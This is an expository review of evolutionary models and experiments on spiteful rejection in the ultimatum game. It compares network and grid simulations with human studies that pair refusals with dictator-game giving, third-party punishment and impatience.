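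The standard population has 50 players, half of them spiteful. In each of a million rounds, every player visits one other and the two play. The visitor adds its payoff to a weight that makes it more likely to visit the same partner again, and all weights fade by 1 per cent per round. The visit itself does not change the host's weights. Players occasionally consider copying someone they often play with, and copy that player if he or she earned more per game than they did in the last round.

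Every population ended up entirely social or entirely spiteful, apart from occasional copying errors, and spite took over when b was large enough relative to c. It could spread from a single player. Everyone learns to visit social players because they give the highest payoffs. Spiteful players therefore mostly play as visitors and rarely meet one another, while social players have to host them.

Fulker and colleagues derive a condition from a simpler version in which each player visits one partner who gives the highest possible payoff. Suppose d = 0.9 and there is one spiteful player, who visits a social player and earns 0.9. The host earns 0.1 from that game, 1 from the player it visits and 1 from a typical second visitor, an average of 0.7. The host may therefore copy the spiteful player, who has no reason to copy the host. Spite is expected to spread if

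3b − c > 2

which in the ultimatum game means d above 0.75. Some hosts are safe, however. At d = 0.9, one with more than seven social visitors still earns more than the spiteful player.

At this point social players meet mostly each other, so assortment averaged over the whole population is slightly positive. Spite should therefore fail under the rule that negative assortment must exceed c/b. Fulker and colleagues conclude that a single number for the whole population does not capture the effect, because social players can meet their own type more often than chance while spiteful players meet theirs less often.

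Local comparison matters at least as much. The lone spiteful player earns more than its host, but the other 48 players earn 1 each, so it would be behind if players compared themselves with the whole population. With the same visiting pattern in a large population, spiteful players earn more than the average social player only once they make up about a quarter of the population. A replicator equation with these payoffs could therefore reproduce a takeover from an even start, but not from a single mutant. Fulker and colleagues also tried a version of the Moran process, in which spite took over less regularly.

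The result also depends on players copying those with a high average payoff per game. In the example, the host earns 2.1 in total from three games, while the spiteful player earns 0.9 from one. When Fulker and colleagues let players copy those with the highest total payoff, spite quickly died out. In the earlier models everyone plays equally often, so totals and averages give the same ranking. If payoffs stand for food or offspring, the total seems the more natural measure, which weakens the biological interpretation of the result.

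For spite to take over, players must also be able to forget. When weights faded by only 0.1 per cent per round, players kept visiting partners who had turned spiteful, and spite did not take over, even with very fast learning.

The full ultimatum game includes fair players, which Prisoner's Delight leaves out. On a network with the simplified linking rule, spite could take over from selfishness and still lose to fairness. In an all-spiteful population, players would visit any fair newcomer, because they earn 0.5 from a fair partner and nothing from each other. A lone fair player would also earn 0.5 per game, the same as its visitors. But two fair players would visit each other, earn 1 from that game and so earn more than the spiteful players.

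### Neighbours on a grid

The spread of spite is limited in a different way when players cannot change partners, because a player who copies a spiteful neighbour stays next to it. On a square grid of selfish players, each playing the ultimatum game with four neighbours at d = 0.9, a lone spiteful player earns 3.6 in total and each of its neighbours earns 3.1, so a neighbour is likely to copy it. The two spiteful players then refuse each other's offers and earn 2.7 each, while the selfish players around them earn 3.1. Spite can therefore persist in scattered individuals among selfish players, but it can't grow in solid clusters.

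Even a lone spiteful player does worse than its fair neighbours, earning 2 against their 3.5. This matters when the grid contains many strategies, as in *Accuracy in strategy imitations promotes the evolution of fairness in the spatial ultimatum game* (Szolnoki, Perc and Szabó, 2012). That study divided offers and demands into equal intervals and scattered all combinations over grids of up to 1,600 by 1,600 players, who copied better-off neighbours with high probability. Strategies that demand more than they offer, the counterpart of spite, died out early, and the survivors offered about as much as they demanded. With more than five intervals a single strategy eventually took over, and it came closer to an even split as the number of intervals grew. With 41 intervals, it typically offered about 0.45. Under random pairing, offers in the full game fall close to zero, so this outcome needs the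 spatial structure.

Szolnoki, Perc and Szabó (2012), in *Defense mechanisms of empathetic players in the spatial ultimatum game*, tested one intruding strategy at a time. The other players followed five strategies in which offers equal demands. Without an intruder, the fair strategy won. An intruder that demanded more than it offered soon died out, and the fair strategy still took over. Lenient intruders, which demanded less than they offered, often survived. They also kept less fair strategies alive, and the fair strategy took over the whole grid only if the intruder offered more than about 0.82.

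## Compare the models with human responders

Players who demand more than they offer died out on the grids of Szolnoki and colleagues, but experimenters find them among people. The models predict that in a spiteful–lenient mixture, everyone who refuses an unfair offer also makes unfair offers, whereas in a lenient–fair mixture, everyone who refuses one offers half. Refusals look the same in both mixtures, so a researcher also has to see how the same person divides money.

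Offers in the ultimatum game are a poor measure of generosity, because a stingy proposer may offer half just to avoid a refusal. Many researchers therefore add a dictator game, in which one person divides a sum and the other must accept the split. A player with a fixed strategy would make the same offer in both games, but people might not.

### Rejecters who give nothing

Brañas-Garza and colleagues ran both games with a representative sample of 754 adults from one city, whom they visited at home, and then with 623 first-year students in a laboratory. The sum was €20 each time. Responders said in advance whether they would accept €0, €2 and so on up to €10.

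In the city, 45 per cent of people refused every offer below half, compared with 19 per cent of the students. Most of these rejecters gave half as dictators (70 per cent in the city and 72 per cent among the students), but 17 and 15 per cent gave nothing. Purely selfish people would also give nothing, but they would never turn down money, so Brañas-Garza and colleagues regard rejecting low offers while giving nothing as a clear symptom of spite. About 58 of the adults and 18 of the students did both, or 8 and 3 per cent of their respective groups.

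In both samples, people who gave nothing in the dictator game refused offers about as often as people who gave half, and both groups refused more often than people who gave something in between. If people refused only because they cared about fairness, refusals should become steadily more common as gifts rise towards half.

### Rejecters who do not punish for others

Yamagishi, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Behavioural Differences and Neural Substrates of Altruistic and Spiteful Punishment*, separated the two types with a different second game. An observer sees how a dictator divides 1,500 yen with another person and can pay to punish the dictator, who loses four yen for each yen the observer spends. The observer has not been treated unfairly, so Yamagishi and colleagues assume that only concern for fairness would lead anyone to pay.

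Yamagishi and colleagues found that 263 of 453 adults from the suburbs of Tokyo (58.1 per cent) refused at least one ultimatum offer of a third or less. Of these, 144 also paid to punish stingy dictators, and the researchers call them altruistic punishers. They call the other 119 spiteful.

They then compared the groups on seven other decisions, such as dictator gifts and cooperation in prisoner's dilemmas, and combined these into a score with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Altruistic punishers averaged 0.35 and spiteful ones −0.33. The published averages imply a mean of about −0.29 for the 129 people who neither refused nor punished. The spiteful group was therefore about as ungenerous as people who accepted every offer. This fits the models, whose spiteful and selfish players make the same offers.

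The label is based on something these people did not do, however, and many of them were not especially selfish. If scores followed a normal distribution, more than a third of the spiteful group were more generous than the average participant. The assumption about their motives is also questionable. Someone who wanted to reduce other people's earnings could do it more cheaply as an observer, removing four yen for each yen spent, than by refusing a 500-yen offer, which removes only two. The 119 refused the low offer when it was made to them but did nothing when it was made to a stranger. This suggests they objected to being treated badly more than they enjoyed harming others.

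Yamagishi and colleagues also found that the left caudate nucleus, a region involved in processing rewards, was larger in spiteful than in altruistic punishers. They suggest that spiteful punishers take pleasure in seeing the other person suffer. The evidence for this is thin, because the p-values lay between 0.035 and 0.044 in a comparison of many brain regions, and Yamagishi and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that a larger caudate means stronger activity during punishment.

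### Impatience and low offers

Espín, Exadaktylos and colleagues (2015), in *Short- and long-run goals in ultimatum bargaining*, looked for a trait that predicts both parts of the spiteful strategy. They asked 713 residents of Granada to choose between smaller sums soon and larger sums later, for example €5 today or up to €10 tomorrow. The same people then played the ultimatum game in both roles.

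Espín and colleagues found that impatient people refused more and offered less than patient people. If their refusals expressed a short-lived urge to enforce fairness, they should also have offered more. Between the most patient and the most impatient participants, offers fell by 4.4 per cent of the sum and the lowest acceptable offer rose by 5.8 per cent. Espín and colleagues then calculated what each person would earn by playing everyone else. Impatient people would earn about as much as patient ones, but their partners would earn up to 3.7 per cent of the sum less. They conclude that impatient people are more spiteful, not worse at bargaining.

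The effect is small, and it does not make impatient people spiteful in the models' sense. The average offer was 46 per cent and the average demand 35 per cent, and even the impatient group offered well above what it demanded. The choices about delay involved no real money, and the study is correlational. It also seems to use the same door-to-door survey as the city sample of Brañas-Garza and colleagues, so it does not independently confirm their result.

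### Whether refusing shows a taste for fairness

Refusals in the ultimatum game are important evidence for strong reciprocity, the theory that people evolved to reward fair treatment and punish unfair treatment even at their own expense. Yamagishi and colleagues disputed this in *Rejection of unfair offers in the ultimatum game* (2012). If one preference for fairness caused both kinds of behaviour, people who refuse low offers should also be more generous and more willing to return trust, but they found no such correlation. Participants' answers after the games suggested that they refused low offers to avoid accepting an inferior status.

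The lack of correlation shows that rejecting an offer does not by itself prove fair-mindedness. It does not show that fair-minded rejecters are rare, because a generous group of rejecters and an ungenerous one can offset each other in the average. In the later Tokyo data, rejecters as a whole scored 0.04 and non-rejecters −0.03, a negligible difference, even though the two groups of rejecters were two-thirds of a standard deviation apart.

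In *Is costly punishment altruistic?*, Brethel-Haurwitz, Stoycos and colleagues (2016) found that people known for extraordinary altruism in real life refused unfair offers no more often than a control group. In *Punishment*, Raihani and Bshary (2019) review a wider range of studies and argue that people often punish to catch up with or overtake the person they punish.

Other findings do not fit spite either. Akdeniz and van Veelen cite an experiment by Blount (1995) in which the rate of refusal depended on whether the other person or a computer had chosen the split. A responder who only wanted to reduce the other person's earnings would refuse in both cases. According to *Rejection of unfair offers can be driven by negative emotions* (2012), a 2009 study led by Yamagishi found that people refuse unfair offers even when this makes the outcome more unequal. Such a refusal leaves the responder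 further behind, without the relative advantage that makes spite beneficial in a small group.

### How the shares compare with the two mixtures

The table compares the three samples with the mixtures predicted for d = 0.9, using r− = 0.15 for the spiteful–lenient mixture. "Stingy" means giving nothing as a dictator in the Spanish samples and not punishing on behalf of others in the Tokyo sample.

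| Population | Rejecters, % of everyone | Stingy, % of rejecters | Fair, % of rejecters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiteful–lenient mixture | 54 | 100 | 0 |
| Lenient–fair mixture | at least 44 | 0 | 100 |
| City adults (Brañas-Garza and colleagues) | 45 | 17 | 70 |
| Students (Brañas-Garza and colleagues) | 19 | 15 | 72 |
| Tokyo adults (Yamagishi and colleagues) | 58 | 45 | 55 |

The share of rejecters in both groups of adults is compatible with either mixture. Behavior in the second game could distinguish them, but it fits neither mixture. Most rejecters in the Spanish samples are fair, as the lenient–fair mixture predicts, but a minority give nothing, which that mixture does not allow. The spiteful–lenient mixture predicts no fair rejecters, yet they are the majority of rejecters in every sample.

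The average offer in the spiteful–lenient mixture is also far too low. At r− = 0.15 it would be 28 per cent of the sum, compared with 46 per cent in Granada. People who would give nothing as dictators evidently offer more when the other side can refuse, and Brañas-Garza and colleagues report that ultimatum offers of zero are extremely rare. The spiteful players of the four-strategy models cannot raise their offers in this way. Huck and Oechssler's vengeful players inherit only a taste for refusing, so they can adjust their offers and resemble human rejecters more closely.

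Spiteful responders may still help to keep offers fair. In the city sample at most 54.5 per cent of people would have accepted an offer of 10 per cent, so a proposer who made one would earn at most 0.49 of the sum on average, less than the 0.5 from an even split. If the 58 spiteful rejecters had been willing to take low offers, up to 62 per cent would have accepted, and the offer could have earned as much as 0.56, more than an even split. These figures are upper limits because some people who would accept 40 per cent would refuse 10.

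### Continuous demands and inferred motives

The models divide behaviour into two categories, but people's behaviour varies by degrees. Brañas-Garza and colleagues count only people who refuse every unequal offer and give nothing. At d = 0.9, a player who gives €2 out of €20 and refuses €2 is already spiteful, even if they would accept €6. The shares of 8 and 3 per cent are therefore probably too low for a comparison with the running example. Under the looser Tokyo criterion, 26 per cent of all participants are spiteful. Some of the gap may reflect real differences between the populations, but nobody has applied both criteria to the same people.

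Akdeniz and van Veelen pooled eight studies in which responders stated their lowest acceptable offer, and found that fewer responders demanded less than a quarter of the sum than demanded between a quarter and a half. If refusing only reduced a player's payoff, and mutation or mistakes kept rejecters in the population, demands should become steadily rarer as they rise from zero. The finding is therefore evidence against the noise-based models of Gale and colleagues and of Rand and colleagues, including the versions that Akdeniz and van Veelen rebuilt, but not against models in which refusing brings some advantage, as it does under negative assortment.

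A second game also leaves the motive uncertain. Someone who gives nothing and refuses a low offer may want to harm the proposer, resent being behind, or be angry. *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers* distinguishes refusing because one prefers the resulting outcome from refusing because anger overrides one's interests. In an evolutionary model, payoffs depend on what players do, so the motive matters only when it changes their behaviour. That can happen when conditions change, for instance when a computer chooses the split and an angry responder has nobody to be angry with.

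### Several routes to the same behaviour

Even an exact count of responders who reject offers out of spite would not show how they evolved. *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game* distinguishes spite in Hamilton's evolutionary sense from psychological spite, and describes spiteful acts as rare in animals but surprisingly common in humans. Experiments with money measure psychological spite, but they do not show how refusing an offer affects, or once affected, anyone's number of children.

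Commitment to refusing low offers is one explanation for rejections that doesn't require spite. As in the reputation model of Nowak and colleagues, responders benefit because those known to refuse low offers get better ones. Akdeniz and van Veelen favour this explanation, and in their simulations average demands rose as proposers became more likely to know a responder's demand. They cite experiments in which people could partly predict who would refuse, even without knowing anyone's reputation. Commitment would benefit stingy people as much as fair ones, so it could lead both to reject low offers.

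A close numerical match would not be enough to show that the model explains the mix of human responders. If people in the Tokyo sample who punished for others but refused nothing stand in for lenient players, the four types make up 28 per cent selfish, 26 spiteful, 13 lenient and 32 fair. The model's long-run figures for a well-mixed population of five, at selection strength 1, were 31, 21, 13.5 and 35. But the model's figures are the shares of time that a whole population spends as each type, while people of different types live side by side in Tokyo. The people standing in for lenient players also pay to punish, which lenient players never do.

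None of these experiments include the quantities that decide the outcome in the models, such as the degree of negative assortment or the number of people who compete with one another. The experimenters matched strangers anonymously, and often at random. The models predict that spite disappears under random pairing in a large population, so spiteful responders must persist because of how people meet and compete outside the laboratory.
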